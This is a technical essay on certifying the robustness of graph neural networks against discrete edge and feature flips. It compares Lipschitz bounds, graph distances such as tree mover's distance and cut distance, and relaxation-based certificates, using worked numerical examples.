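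It is easy to exclude some of these points by keeping every feature between 0 and 1 and limiting the total change to k, as linear relaxations for binary features do. For a linear margin, the worst point in this smaller set is always a combination of flips an attacker could make. For other functions, the set can still contain harmful fractional points, such as x = ½ above. Günnemann describes the same effect for edges, where letting an edge take any value between 0 and 1 gives a superset of the predictions an attacker can reach.

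### Jumps that the gradient misses

The opposite error is to estimate the effect of a flip from the gradient at the input. The function ReLU(x − ½) has gradient 0 at x = 0, yet it rises by ½ when x changes to 1. If the margin is 0.4 minus this function, the gradient-based estimate of the margin after the flip is 0.4, but the true margin is −0.1.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, point out that an attacker who relies on the gradient can misjudge the effect of a flip or choose an impossible one, such as adding a word that is already there. They instead use integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path between two inputs. For ReLU(x − ½), the average slope between 0 and 1 is ½, which equals the effect of the flip. But their paths start from a matrix of all zeros or all ones, so many entries change together, and the score of one entry only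 approximates the effect of flipping it alone.

Edges also interact. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) notes that in a two-layer GNN, the presence of one edge affects the gradient for another edge at the same node. Gradients computed on the original graph can therefore become outdated after the first edge flip.

An attacker can accept such errors, since running the network on the altered graph shows whether the attack worked. A Taylor-based certificate must instead include a proven limit on everything the gradient leaves out. In the curvature certificate of Entesari and colleagues, this limit is K.

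With a sound K, the certificate is valid but often weak. ReLU has no finite K, so we can replace it with the smooth function log(1 + e^(10(x − ½)))/10, whose slope at x = 0 is about 0.007 and whose second derivative is at most 2.5. When x flips from 0 to 1, the curvature bound allows a change of up to 0.007 + 2.5/2, or about 1.26. The true change is still 0.5, and even the Lipschitz bound allows only 1.

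The curvature certificate works best for small steps, over which the gradient can change little, but even a single flip is a step of length 1. If g is the length of the margin's gradient at the input, k flips can lower the margin by up to g√k + Kk/2. For a margin of 1 and g = 0.5, certifying one flip requires K below 1, two flips require K below 0.29, and three require K below 0.09. Four flips cannot be certified even if K is 0, because g√4 already equals the margin.

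### A Lipschitz constant for flips

We can avoid fractional inputs altogether by measuring distance in flips. Brau and colleagues define the Lipschitz condition for any set of inputs with a distance between them, so the inputs don't need to be continuous. For a margin f, the discrete Lipschitz constant is

D = maximum of |f(G) − f(G′)|,

where G and G′ are any two admissible graphs that differ by one flip. A "flip" can be a changed feature or a changed edge. If an attacker makes k flips one after another, each changes the margin by at most D, so the total change is at most kD. The certificate covers k flips if kD is smaller than the margin. (Every intermediate graph must be admissible too. If the attacker has to preserve all degrees, for instance, single edge flips are not allowed, and one would have to count complete rewirings instead.)

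D is 0 for the function that rises to c/2 and returns to 0, however large c is, and ½ for ReLU(x − ½). D therefore avoids both errors that come from treating the inputs as continuous.

The maximum has to cover flips from every admissible graph. Using the largest change from any single flip on the given graph is unsound for budgets above one. Suppose a graph has three isolated nodes a, b and c, and the attacker can add only the edges a–b and b–c. Node c has feature 1 and the others have feature 0. A two-layer GCN with all weights equal to 1 gives node a the output 0, and a's margin is 0.1 minus this output. Adding either edge alone leaves the margin unchanged, because a is still not connected to c. Adding both creates the path a–b–c, which raises a's output to 1/6 and lowers its margin to about −0.07.

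The true D is 1/6, because adding b–c has an effect of that size once a–b exists. Checking only single flips from the original graph would give D = 0, which would imply that any number of flips is safe. Using D = 1/6 gives a sound but pessimistic certificate. It certifies no flips, because 1/6 is more than the margin of 0.1, although any single flip is safe.

Checking every combination of flips soon becomes impractical. A graph with 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs of nodes, so there are 4,950 single flips and about 12 million ways to flip two pairs. A computer can check all of these for a small network. But there are about 2.5·10¹⁶ ways to flip five pairs, and checking them at a million graphs per second would take almost 800 years.

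Computing the discrete constant D by enumeration is no easier. For a budget of five flips, it requires running the network on the same graphs, which would already show whether the prediction can change. Computing a single D for all graphs with 100 nodes would require running it on about 10¹⁴⁹⁰ graphs. D is therefore useful only if we can bound it without enumeration.

### Bounding the effect of one flip

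*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes such a bound for text classifiers. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The classifiers first convert each character to a vector. Inserting or deleting a character changes this sequence by at most the length of the longest character vector, and replacing one changes it by at most the largest distance between two character vectors. The method multiplies the larger of these two numbers by a constant for each later layer. The certified number of edits is the margin divided by the result, rounded down.

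The method, LipsLev, also divides each layer by its Lipschitz constant during training. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, it certified that 38.80% of the test texts stay correctly classified after any single edit, and 13.93% after any two. It needed one run of the network per text and was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. However, only the first step of the bound uses the discrete input. The bound still multiplies the constants of the later layers, which may make it loose.

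A similar bound works for binary features in a two-layer GCN. Flipping word j at node u adds or removes row j of W₁, so its effect depends on the length of that row instead of the spectral norm of the whole matrix. Let w again be the output weight vector of the margin at node v. Following the change through both layers gives

D ≤ max_u (Â²)_vu · max_j ‖row j of W₁‖ · ‖w‖.

This holds from any feature matrix, because ReLU never increases a change, and so it is sound for any number of flips.

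The gain can be large. Suppose W₁ has 1,433 rows, one per word, and 16 columns. Let every row have length 0.2 and w have length 1. The squared entries of W₁ add up to about 57. This total is the sum of at most 16 squared singular values, so the spectral norm is at least √(57/16), or about 1.89. For node a on the path a–b–c, the node-level Euclidean bound on the margin's constant is then at least 0.56 × 1.89, or about 1.07. With a margin of 1, the radius is at most 0.94, which certifies no flips. The largest entry in row a of Â² is 0.42, so D is at most 0.42 × 0.2, or about 0.083, which certifies 11 flips.

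The Euclidean bound grows with √k and the flip bound with k, so the Euclidean bound is eventually smaller. In this example, that happens only after about 160 flips, when both bounds already allow the margin to fall by more than 13.

For edges, the normalisation again weakens the bound, because D has to cover graphs in which earlier deletions have already lowered the degrees. At a node of degree 6 whose neighbours have at least as many edges, the endpoint bound limits the change in Â from one deletion to 0.37. After four deletions at that node, its degree is 2 and the bound for the next deletion is 1.1. If the attacker may choose any edge, D has to allow for the worst of these cases at every flip.

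### What standard Lipschitz networks cannot fit

The weakness can come from the network as well as the certificate, because constraining a network's Lipschitz constant can prevent it from separating binary inputs by a good margin. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues proved this for the maximum norm and a class they call standard Lipschitz networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a bias and applies an activation. The absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1, and the activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so every layer has a constant of at most 1 in the maximum norm.

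The theorem concerns symmetric Boolean functions, such as AND, OR and majority, which take d bits and return 0 or 1 depending only on how many of the bits are 1. For every such function that isn't constant, there is a set of binary vectors, labelled by the function, on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify every vector at a radius above 1/(2d). A different classifier, which scores each class by minus the distance to the nearest example of that class, has Lipschitz constant 1 and can reach a certified radius of ½ on any set of binary vectors.

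The OR function illustrates why these bounds are weak on discrete inputs. It assigns label 0 to the all-zero input and label 1 to each of the d inputs with a single 1. Flipping bit i of the all-zero input changes a first-layer unit by at most the absolute value of that unit's i-th weight. These absolute values add up to at most 1, so the unit's changes over the d separate flips also add up to at most 1. The same limit holds in every later layer, because the weights there satisfy the same constraint. The changes in the two class scores therefore add up to at most 2 over all d flips, and at least one flip changes the scores by at most 2/d in total. Since the label must change at that flip, the margins before and after it add up to at most 2/d, and one of them is at most 1/d. In the maximum norm, the certified radius of a network with Lipschitz constant 1 is half the margin, so the radius at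 one of these two inputs is at most 1/(2d).

With 1,433 features, the limit is about 0.00035 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also prove that for every symmetric function, some standard Lipschitz network reaches the limit.

The theorem shows that the usual way of constraining the weights can waste almost all of the distance between two classes. Adding units or layers doesn't help, and neither does switching to another activation that acts on each entry separately. The theorem does not show that flips are impossible to certify. In the OR example, no correct classifier could be robust to every flip, because the two labels are one flip apart.

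The result also covers GNNs that average the vectors of each node's neighbours and satisfy the same weight constraint, because on a fixed graph they are standard Lipschitz networks. It does not automatically cover GNNs that use symmetric normalisation, because a row of Â can sum to more than 1. It also does not apply to networks constrained in the Euclidean norm, such as GCORN.

Networks can avoid this limit by comparing or sorting values instead of only adding them. A unit that computes the largest of its inputs represents OR directly, and its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of units that compute maximum-norm distances can represent any Boolean function. Networks that only sort pairs of values need depth proportional to d for some functions. Zhang and colleagues' design, SortNet, sorts all the values in a layer. It certified 93.40%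 of MNIST test images at a maximum-norm radius of 0.3, but they tested it only on images.

### The discrete modulus of continuity

Using a single constant means assuming that the tenth flip can do as much damage as the first. In the example where one feature had an effect of 0.45 and 16 had effects of 0.05, D is 0.45, which certifies only two flips, although eleven are safe. It would be better to know the largest possible change for each number of flips, which here is 0.45 for one flip, 0.50 for two and 0.55 for three.

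The modulus of continuity of a function f, written ω(t), is the largest change in f between any two inputs at most t apart. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which ω(t) ≤ Lt at every distance t, but ω(t) can be much less than Lt at some distances. If f is the margin, an input change of size t cannot flip a prediction with margin M when ω(t) < M.

*Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) proposes a discrete modulus of continuity, which takes the maximum only over pairs of inputs in a dataset. "Discrete" here refers to this finite sample, not to binary features. The method needs no access to the weights and works for any architecture.

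Like the largest sampled gradient, it can underestimate the Lipschitz constant but not overestimate it, because leaving out pairs can only lower the maximum. It therefore doesn't give a guarantee. For a one-layer network on a housing dataset, the estimate was 1.11 and the exact value was 1.12.

Dölz and colleagues prove that if every possible input lies within r/2 of a sample, the discrete modulus is at most 3ω(r) below the true modulus ω. Since ω is unknown, one could replace ω(r) with Lr, where L is a sound Lipschitz bound. The resulting bound can improve on the ordinary bound Lt only if r is below t/3. For one flip, t is 1, so every input would have to lie within 1/6 of a sample. A sample can be that close to at most one binary vector, so the 1,433 features of a single Cora paper would require at least 2¹⁴³³ samples, or about 10⁴³¹.

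Lower bounds can still expose errors in upper bounds. For a three-layer network with 50 units per layer, the product bound was 134 and ECLipsE gave 4.10. But Dölz and colleagues found a pair of inputs between which the output changed 5.22 times as much as the input, so 4.10 cannot be a valid upper bound. They report the same problem for three other networks. The pair doesn't contradict the product bound of 134, but it shows that this bound was at most about 26 times too large.

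Dölz and colleagues used the discrete modulus only to examine trained networks. Their data were tables of numbers and images, and they always used the Euclidean distance. The definition allows other distances, so applying the modulus to graphs would first require choosing a distance between two graphs.

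## How should the distance between two graphs be measured?

A Lipschitz certificate covers every graph within a certain distance of the original, so which graphs it covers depends on how distance is measured. Feature vectors are usually compared using a norm. Graphs are harder to compare because two of them may have different numbers of nodes, or the same nodes in a different order. To certify a network, we need a Lipschitz constant for it in the chosen distance and must know how far an attacker's edits can move the graph.

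### Counting edges

The simplest distance is the number of node pairs that have an edge in one graph but not in the other. It can be computed in one pass over the two edge lists, and a certificate of radius k means that no set of up to k edge additions or deletions changes the prediction. If the nodes and their features are fixed, every network is Lipschitz in this distance, because there are only finitely many graphs to compare. The Lipschitz constant is the discrete constant D for edge flips, which is hard to bound.

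This count requires knowing which node of one graph corresponds to which node of the other. That is easy in Cora, where each node is a particular paper. But two files that describe the same molecule may list its atoms in different orders. The paths a–b–c and b–a–c differ in two edges, although both are paths of three nodes.

### Graph edit distance

To remove the dependence on order, we can rename the nodes of one graph so that as few edges as possible differ. The number that remains is the graph edit distance,

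d(A, A′) = minimum over all relabellings P of the number of edges in which A and PA′Pᵀ differ,

and it is 0 for the two paths. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, justify this construction in general. They start from any distance that relabelling both graphs in the same way leaves unchanged, and minimise it over relabellings of one graph. They prove that the result is the only distance that treats all relabelled versions of a graph alike, never exceeds the original distance, and is as large as these two conditions allow.

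Deciding whether the graph edit distance is below a given number is NP-hard. Even a graph with 20 nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings. An upper bound for a particular pair of graphs is easier to get, since any relabelling gives one.

A certificate doesn't require computing the graph edit distance. GNNs are normally equivariant, which means that reordering the nodes reorders the outputs in the same way. Suppose a certificate covers all changes of up to k edges with the nodes matched, and G′ is within graph edit distance k of G. Then some reordering of the nodes of G′ gives a graph that differs from G in at most k edges, so the certificate guarantees the network's predictions for that graph. By equivariance, the network makes the same predictions for the corresponding nodes of G′. The ordinary certificate therefore also holds for graph edit distance, as Schuchardt and colleagues point out.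 The additional graphs it covers are reorderings of those already covered, so it offers no protection against further edits.

Schuchardt and colleagues also let the user set separate costs for adding and deleting edges and features. Earlier deterministic certificates could only forbid a type of edit or give it the same cost as the others. Extending those certificates mostly meant solving knapsack problems, which involve finding the most harmful set of edits within a limit on total cost.

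Assigning different distances to different edits can also improve a Lipschitz bound. Suppose that, from any admissible graph, adding an edge lowers a margin by at most 0.1 and deleting one lowers it by at most 0.3. If every edit counts as distance 1, the Lipschitz constant is 0.3, and a margin of 1 covers three edits of any kind. If a deletion counts as 3 and an addition still counts as 1, the constant is 0.1, and the same margin covers a total distance of 9. This allows three deletions, nine additions, or one deletion and six additions.

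### Distances between graph matrices

Engineers who study signals on graphs usually measure the change in a graph matrix S, such as A or Â. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) uses the spectral norm of the difference between two such matrices, minimised over relabellings of the nodes. If the nodes are already matched, power iteration estimates this norm quickly. If they aren't, even checking whether the distance is 0 means deciding whether the two graphs are the same up to relabelling.

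Their theorems concern networks made of graph filters, which combine several powers of S. Let H(λ) be a filter's response to eigenvalue λ, and suppose that |H(λ)| never exceeds 1 and that H has Lipschitz constant C. If the distance between S and Ŝ is at most ε, the distance between the filters H(S) and H(Ŝ) is at most

C(1 + δ√N)·ε + O(ε²).

N is the number of nodes. The misalignment δ measures how far the eigenvectors of S are from those of the perturbation E = Ŝ − S, after the best relabelling. O(ε²) is a remainder that shrinks like ε² as ε goes to zero.

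The formula cannot be used as a certificate as it stands, even though it looks like a Lipschitz bound. Computing δ requires an eigendecomposition of the particular perturbation, while a certificate has to cover every perturbation in the budget. Gama and colleagues show that δ is never above 8, but for Cora's 2,708 nodes this still allows a constant of 417C, whereas the true constant for the filter that multiplies by S once is 1.

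The remainder is unknown, and for edge edits it need not be small. Take two nodes joined by an edge and a filter that multiplies by Â twice. Deleting the edge changes the filter by

Â′² − Â² = (ÂE + EÂ) + E².

Here the part in brackets, which is the first-order estimate, is exactly zero, while E² has norm 1. The remainder is the whole change.

If the nodes are matched, a standard argument from matrix analysis avoids both problems. Let λᵢ and vᵢ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of S, and μⱼ and uⱼ those of Ŝ. Then

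vᵢᵀ(S − Ŝ)uⱼ = (λᵢ − μⱼ)·vᵢᵀuⱼ,

vᵢᵀ(H(S) − H(Ŝ))uⱼ = (H(λᵢ) − H(μⱼ))·vᵢᵀuⱼ.

The absolute value of the second line is at most C times that of the first. Squaring both and summing over all i and j shows that the Euclidean norm of the entries of H(S) − H(Ŝ) is at most C times that of S − Ŝ. Editing one edge changes Â only in two rows and two columns, so the change has rank at most 4 and the Euclidean norm of its entries is therefore at most twice its spectral norm. One edit thus changes the filter by at most 2C·‖Â′ − Â‖₂. This bound holds for graphs of any size and has no remainder term.

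For a whole network with L layers and F features in each hidden layer, Gama and colleagues multiply the filter's constant by L·F^(L−1) and describe the result as quite loose. With two layers and 16 features, the factor is 32. But because no filter response exceeds 1, such a network turns a signal of length 1 into an output of length at most 16, so its outputs on any two graphs differ by at most 32. With C = 1 and δ = 8, the theorem gives a bound below 32 for Cora only if ε is below 0.0024, while deleting a paper's only link changes Â by at least 0.5.

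Gama and colleagues also study relative perturbations, which change strong connections more than weak ones. They write the new matrix, after relabelling, as

Ŝ = S + ES + SE,

and measure the change by ‖E‖₂. The simplest case, which *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019) works through, is an edge dilation that multiplies every edge weight by the same factor. If all weights grow by 10%, an eigenvalue of 1 moves to 1.1 and an eigenvalue of 100 moves to 110. A stable filter must therefore be nearly flat at large eigenvalues but may change quickly near zero. Gama and colleagues call such a filter integral Lipschitz, and the condition is that |λH′(λ)| never exceeds some constant C. This is the quantity that Arghal and colleagues can limit during training. For dilations and changes close to them, the bound is 2C‖E‖₂ plus a remainder, whatever the number of nodes.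 For other relative changes, the factor 1 + δ√N returns.

This distance suits gradual changes in edge weights, but it can't describe some edits, such as connecting two nodes that have no edges. If S has no self-loops, the rows and columns for these nodes in S are zero, so the entry for this pair in ES + SE is zero for every E.

Gama and colleagues study graphs that change over time and errors in inferring a graph. They explicitly set crafted attacks aside and don't try to certify against them. Their main conclusion is that a linear filter can't both be stable and distinguish signals at large eigenvalues, whereas a GNN can because its activations move part of the signal to smaller eigenvalues. Kenlay also treats "stability bounds" for node vectors separately from certificates.

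### Distances built from message passing

*Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) compares graphs by comparing their nodes' computation trees. A node's computation tree has the node at its root, the node's neighbours as children, their neighbours at the next level, and so on, with one level below the root for each layer of the GNN. On the path a–b–c, the tree of b has b at the root, a and c as its children, and b again as the child of each.

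The distance between two trees is defined recursively as the distance between the features at their roots, plus a weight w times the smallest total distance over all matchings of their subtrees. If one root has fewer children, blank trees with zero features fill the gaps. The tree mover's distance (TMD) between two graphs is the smallest total distance over all matchings of their nodes' trees, with blank trees again making up any difference in number. Relabelling the nodes doesn't change the TMD, and computing it doesn't require matching the nodes in advance.

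Suppose every node on the path has the feature 1, and we delete the edge b–c. For a one-layer network, the trees have two levels and w is 1. The roots a, b and c go from having 1, 2 and 1 children to having 1, 1 and 0, and the smallest total distance over all matchings is 2.

For GIN, which adds the neighbours' vectors, Chuang and Jegelka prove that

|h(G) − h(G′)| ≤ K₁ · K₂ ⋯ K_(k+1) · TMD(G, G′),

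where h is the output of a network with k layers for a whole graph, and the K's are the Lipschitz constants of its learned functions, including the one applied after adding up all the nodes. The weights w depend on the level of the tree and come from Pascal's triangle. For two layers they are 2 and 1/2. The constant contains nothing about the graph, whose whole influence is in the distance.

The bound is exact in the path example. If the learned functions leave their inputs unchanged, the one-layer output falls from 7 to 5, a change of 2. With two layers it falls from 17 to 9, a change of 8, which equals the TMD.

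Computing the TMD requires solving a series of optimal-transport problems, which find the matchings with the smallest total distance. This took 0.34 seconds per pair of graphs with about 30 nodes and 32 seconds per pair with about 284 nodes. That is fast enough to compare two given graphs but too slow to try every combination of edits.

The TMD between two different graphs can be zero. For example, every node has two neighbours in both a ring of six identical nodes and a pair of separate triangles made of the same nodes, so all the computation trees are the same. A GNN of this kind can't distinguish the two graphs either. Chuang and Jegelka consider this desirable because a distance for studying a model should treat graphs as identical when the model does. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason, which is that computing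 a distance that is zero only for identical graphs, up to relabelling, is at least as hard as solving the graph isomorphism problem. However, if the correct label depends on whether a molecule has one ring or two, a certificate in TMD guarantees that the network will give both graphs the same label, so one will be wrong.

Other constructions compare nested probability distributions instead of trees. According to *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (2024), the two approaches look different but can describe the same message passing. In *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026), Chernikova, Laber and colleagues define the Feature Convolution Distance for graphs whose node features are uncertain. It treats the features as random variables and compares their distributions with the Wasserstein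 distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Message-passing networks are globally Lipschitz with respect to the Feature Convolution Distance, and they use this to bound how well the networks generalise. To certify robustness, they instead track the means and variances of the features through the network, which gives probabilistic certificates against feature changes measured in the Euclidean norm.

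### Cut distance

The cut distance comes from the theory of very large graphs. For two graphs on the same N nodes, with adjacency matrices A and A′, each choice of a set of rows and a set of columns selects a block of A − A′. The cut norm of A − A′ is the largest absolute value of the sum of the entries in any such block, divided by N². The cut distance is the smallest cut norm over all relabellings of the nodes, and it extends to graphs of different sizes by dividing nodes into fractions. Computing the cut norm exactly is NP-hard, but polynomial-time methods can approximate it within a constant factor.

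Two random graphs with 10,000 nodes each, where every pair of nodes has an edge with probability 1/2, differ in about 25 million edges, but their cut distance is almost certainly below 0.02 because the differences cancel over any large block. This makes the cut distance useful for studying a GNN on graphs of growing size. *Graph Neural Networks: Architectures, Stability and Transferability*, by Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro, shows that if a sequence of graphs converges to a limit object called a graphon, the outputs of a GNN converge as well. In 2023, Levie proved that message-passing networks are Lipschitz in a version of the cut distance if they divide the sum over neighbours by the number of nodes in the graph.

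The cut distance is nearly useless for a sparse graph such as Cora, because deleting all 5,429 links changes the graph by a distance of at most 2 × 5,429/2,708², or about 0.0015. Any larger certified radius would mean that the prediction stays the same even when every edge is removed.

### How far does one edit move the graph?

Users who worry about attackers usually count edits, so a certificate stated in any other distance must be converted to edits. The table gives the size of four edits under each distance. All node features are 1, the TMD is for one layer, and in the other columns the nodes are matched so that as few edges as possible differ.

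| Edit | Edges changed | Change in Â | TMD | Cut norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only edge of a two-node graph | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Delete one edge of a complete graph of 100 nodes | 1 | 0.0101 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Delete 50 edges of that graph, one at each node | 50 | 0.0101 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Turn a ring of six nodes into two triangles | 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.06 |

Deleting 50 edges from the complete graph changes Â no more than deleting one, because every node loses the same share of its neighbours. A radius of 0.02 in the spectral norm would therefore cover all 50 deletions but not the single deletion in the two-node graph.

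For GIN the conversion is straightforward. If every feature vector has length 1, Chuang and Jegelka's result for a deleted edge implies that, for two layers, the TMD grows by at most

4 + 2(d_u + d_v),

where d_u and d_v are the degrees of the two endpoints before the deletion, without self-loops. For the edge b–c on the path this is 10, compared with a true value of 8. For a link between a hub with 168 neighbours and a node with no other links, it is 342, and the true value is at least 340. In the molecules of MUTAG, no atom has more than three neighbours, so one deletion moves the graph by at most 16. If the network predicts one class for positive outputs and the other for negative ones, and all its K's are 1, an output above 16 certifies the prediction against any single deletion and an output above 32 against any two.

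Chuang and Jegelka don't take this step. In their robustness experiment on MUTAG, the bound lies above the observed changes, but they estimate its constant from sampled pairs of graphs, so the estimate can be too small.

### Does choosing the distance beg the question?

Any network f is Lipschitz with constant 1 if the distance between two graphs G and G′ is defined as |f(G) − f(G′)|. The resulting certificate proves nothing about the network's robustness, because it guarantees only that the output barely changes between graphs whose outputs barely differ.

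TMD is less circular than this. It depends on the network's depth and on how the network combines neighbours, but not on the trained weights, and computing it doesn't require running the network. It also captures something about the data. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, given only the TMDs between graphs, reached 92.2% accuracy on MUTAG, while GIN reached 89.4%. The difference is within the variation between runs, but a distance that reflected only the quirks of one network would be unlikely to do so well.

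I find this reply convincing for generalisation but much less so for attacks. An attacker who can add three edges is limited by the number of edges, not by TMD. The Lipschitz constant therefore helps against such an attacker only with a bound on how far three added edges can move the graph in TMD, and that bound may be large.

Generalisation concerns how a network behaves on graphs it hasn't seen, where no attacker sets a budget. Chuang and Jegelka bound the error on a new set of graphs by the sum of three terms: the error on the original set, the network's Lipschitz constant times the TMD-based distance between the two sets, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. They trained networks to predict whether chemicals cause cancer in one group of rodents and tested them on others. The TMD-based distance between the groups correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.71, compared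 with 0.49 for an older graph distance.

Wittig and colleagues use computable constants to show when a GNN can learn an algorithm, such as one for shortest paths, from finitely many examples. Their "Lipschitz certificate" is an upper bound on the network's constant, such as the product bound, and doesn't certify any individual prediction. They choose training graphs so that every possible input lies within a distance r of one of them. If the network has a constant of at most B and the target algorithm one of at most B*, the error on any input is at most

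B·r + (error on the nearest training graph) + B*·r.

With B = B* = 2, r = 0.1 and a training error of at most 0.05 on every example, this is 0.45. Training penalises B only when B exceeds B*. The argument requires a distance in which finitely many graphs can cover all the others, including arbitrarily large ones. Suitable distances built from computation trees meet this requirement, but edge counts don't.

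Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, keep the graph fixed and measure the largest change to any node's initial features. Networks that take the mean, maximum or minimum over neighbours, and then average over all nodes, have a Lipschitz constant for this distance that doesn't grow with the graph. Networks that sum over neighbours have such a constant only if the degrees are bounded. These constants don't bound the effect of editing edges. Nerem and colleagues also prove that networks with such a constant, even with random node features, can't approximate every bounded graph function equally well at all sizes.

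Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *Learning Graded Sparse Mechanisms*, answer the charge of circularity more directly by deriving the distance from axioms about functions of a weighted set, such as a node's neighbours. The axioms limit each element's influence to its weight, limit the effect of shifting weight between elements, and require that the order of the elements doesn't matter. The functions that satisfy them are exactly the Lipschitz functions with respect to one particular matching distance, so nobody has to pick a distance to suit a model. The axioms are still a choice, as Kozdoba and Mannor acknowledge for the one about shifting weight, and a different version of that axiom would give a different distance. In simulated flocks of moving particles, their bound on the gap between training and test error was between a thirtieth and a sixth of the value at which it would be uninformative.

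## How do these bounds compare with certificates built for discrete graphs?

With a Lipschitz certificate, one computes a radius and then works out how many flips fit inside it. Certificates built for discrete graphs start with a budget of flips. Most of them compute or bound the network's worst-case margin, while a few replace the network with a vote that a limited number of flips cannot overturn.

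### Linear relaxation for binary features

Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 certificate covers flips of binary features on a fixed graph. Normalisation causes no trouble because Â is a known matrix. The difficulties are that the ReLUs make the margin non-convex and that the features can only be 0 or 1, so Zügner and Günnemann relax both the ReLUs and the binary constraint.

They first bound the input of each ReLU over all allowed flips. In the first layer, these bounds are as tight as possible, because adding an absent word or removing a present one changes a hidden unit by a known weight, and one can add up the largest changes that the budget allows. ReLUs whose input cannot change sign within these bounds need no relaxation. They relax each of the others to a triangle. For example, if the input a lies between −1 and 3, the true output is max(a, 0), but the relaxed output may be anything from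 max(a, 0) to ¾(a + 1). At a = 0, it may be any value between 0 and 0.75.

If each feature may also take any value between 0 and 1, finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program. Its minimum is a lower bound on the worst-case margin, but solving the program for every node would be slow. Any feasible point of its dual, a related maximisation problem, also gives a lower bound, and Zügner and Günnemann give a formula for a good point. Evaluating the formula takes about as long as running the network on the node's neighbourhood once per class. Optimising the dual instead would have raised the average number of certified flips by only 0.54 on Cora-ML (a larger version of Cora), 0.18 on CiteSeer and 2.3 on PubMed.

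Zügner and Günnemann also claim that relaxing the features loses nothing once the ReLUs are relaxed, because the linear program always has a binary optimum. This is not true in general. Take the earlier margin

1 − 100 · (ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(x − 1)),

which had a Lipschitz radius of 0.01. At x = 0 and x = 1 it equals 1, even with the relaxed ReLUs. The linear program can choose x = ½, where the margin is −49. The certificate remains sound, but fractional inputs can weaken it just as they weaken a Lipschitz bound.

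The overall loss in the experiments was moderate. The dual solution can also be used to choose which flips to try, and running the real network with those flips often produced an actual attack. For ordinary GCNs with one hidden layer, at most 30% of the nodes remained undecided at any budget. The table compares ordinary training with a robust training method that uses the certificate.

| Dataset | Training | Nodes certified at 12 flips | Average certified flips | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes |
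|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | ordinary | 54% | 16.4 | 83% |
| Cora-ML | robust | 91% | 35.6 | 83% |
| CiteSeer | ordinary | 17% | 6.8 | 67% |
| CiteSeer | robust | 76% | 18.5 | 68% |
| PubMed | ordinary | 15% | 5.8 | 86% |
| PubMed | robust | 63% | 47.6 | 86% |

The robust method penalises nodes whose certified worst-case margin falls below a target. The target is 2.2 for labelled nodes, which corresponds to a probability of 90% with two classes, and only 0.4 for unlabelled nodes, because their predicted classes may be wrong. Nodes were easier to certify if the network gave most of their neighbourhood the same class. Nodes of medium degree were the easiest to certify. A node with many neighbours gives the attacker many places to make changes, while each neighbour of a node with few neighbours has a large influence on it.

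A Euclidean Lipschitz certificate covers twelve flips only if its radius exceeds √12. If an isolated paper has 20 words, its feature vector has length √20. In a network without biases whose scores have Lipschitz constant L, the paper's margin can then be at most √2·L·√20. The certificate requires a margin above √2·L·√12, which is 77% of that maximum. Neighbours make this requirement easier to meet because averaging dilutes a change at any one node, but the bound still assumes that every flip points in the worst direction, whereas the relaxation uses the actual weights and the words in the paper.

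Suppose each of the paper's 20 words contributes 0.045 to a linear margin of 1, and adding any other word raises the margin by 0.045. Deleting all 20 words would leave a margin of 0.1, so no set of flips can change the prediction. The relaxation is exact here and certifies the prediction for any number of flips, while the discrete Lipschitz constant of 0.045 certifies it for only 22.

### Relaxing the edges

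Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 certificate for edge deletions in GCNs optimises over the entries of Â under linear constraints. These entries are unknowns that multiply other unknowns, so the problem is a jointly constrained bilinear program.

Products of unknowns are not convex, so one has to relax them too. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the usual linear relaxation allows their product at x = y = ½ to be anything from 0 to ½, although the true value is ¼. Splitting the range of x at ½ and relaxing each half separately gives exactly ¼ at this point. Branch and bound repeats such splits wherever the bound is still too loose. Zügner and Günnemann certified up to twice as many nodes this way as with a standard linear relaxation, but the method requires a search for each node.

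In the same year, Jin and colleagues certified graph classification against edge changes. They also used a convex relaxation and its dual, and trained networks with the resulting bounds. Newer verifiers have made such relaxations unnecessary for some architectures, but the verifiers discussed below do not support the symmetric normalisation of a GCN.

### Exact certificates from random walks

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) finds the worst set of edge changes without a relaxation for one family of networks. These networks first compute scores for each node from its own features and then mix the scores along random walks. The mixing weights come from personalised PageRank, which is the share of time a random walker spends at each node if it follows links with probability α and otherwise jumps back to its starting point.

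Let r_v be the lead of one class over another at node v before mixing, and m_v the lead after mixing. Then

m_v = (1 − α)·r_v + α · (average of m_u over the nodes u that v links to).

Suppose α = 0.85 and a node with r = 0.5 links to two nodes whose leads are 1 and −1. The leads average 0, so the node's margin is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.075. If an attacker deletes the link to the node whose lead is 1, the average becomes −1 and the margin falls to −0.775.

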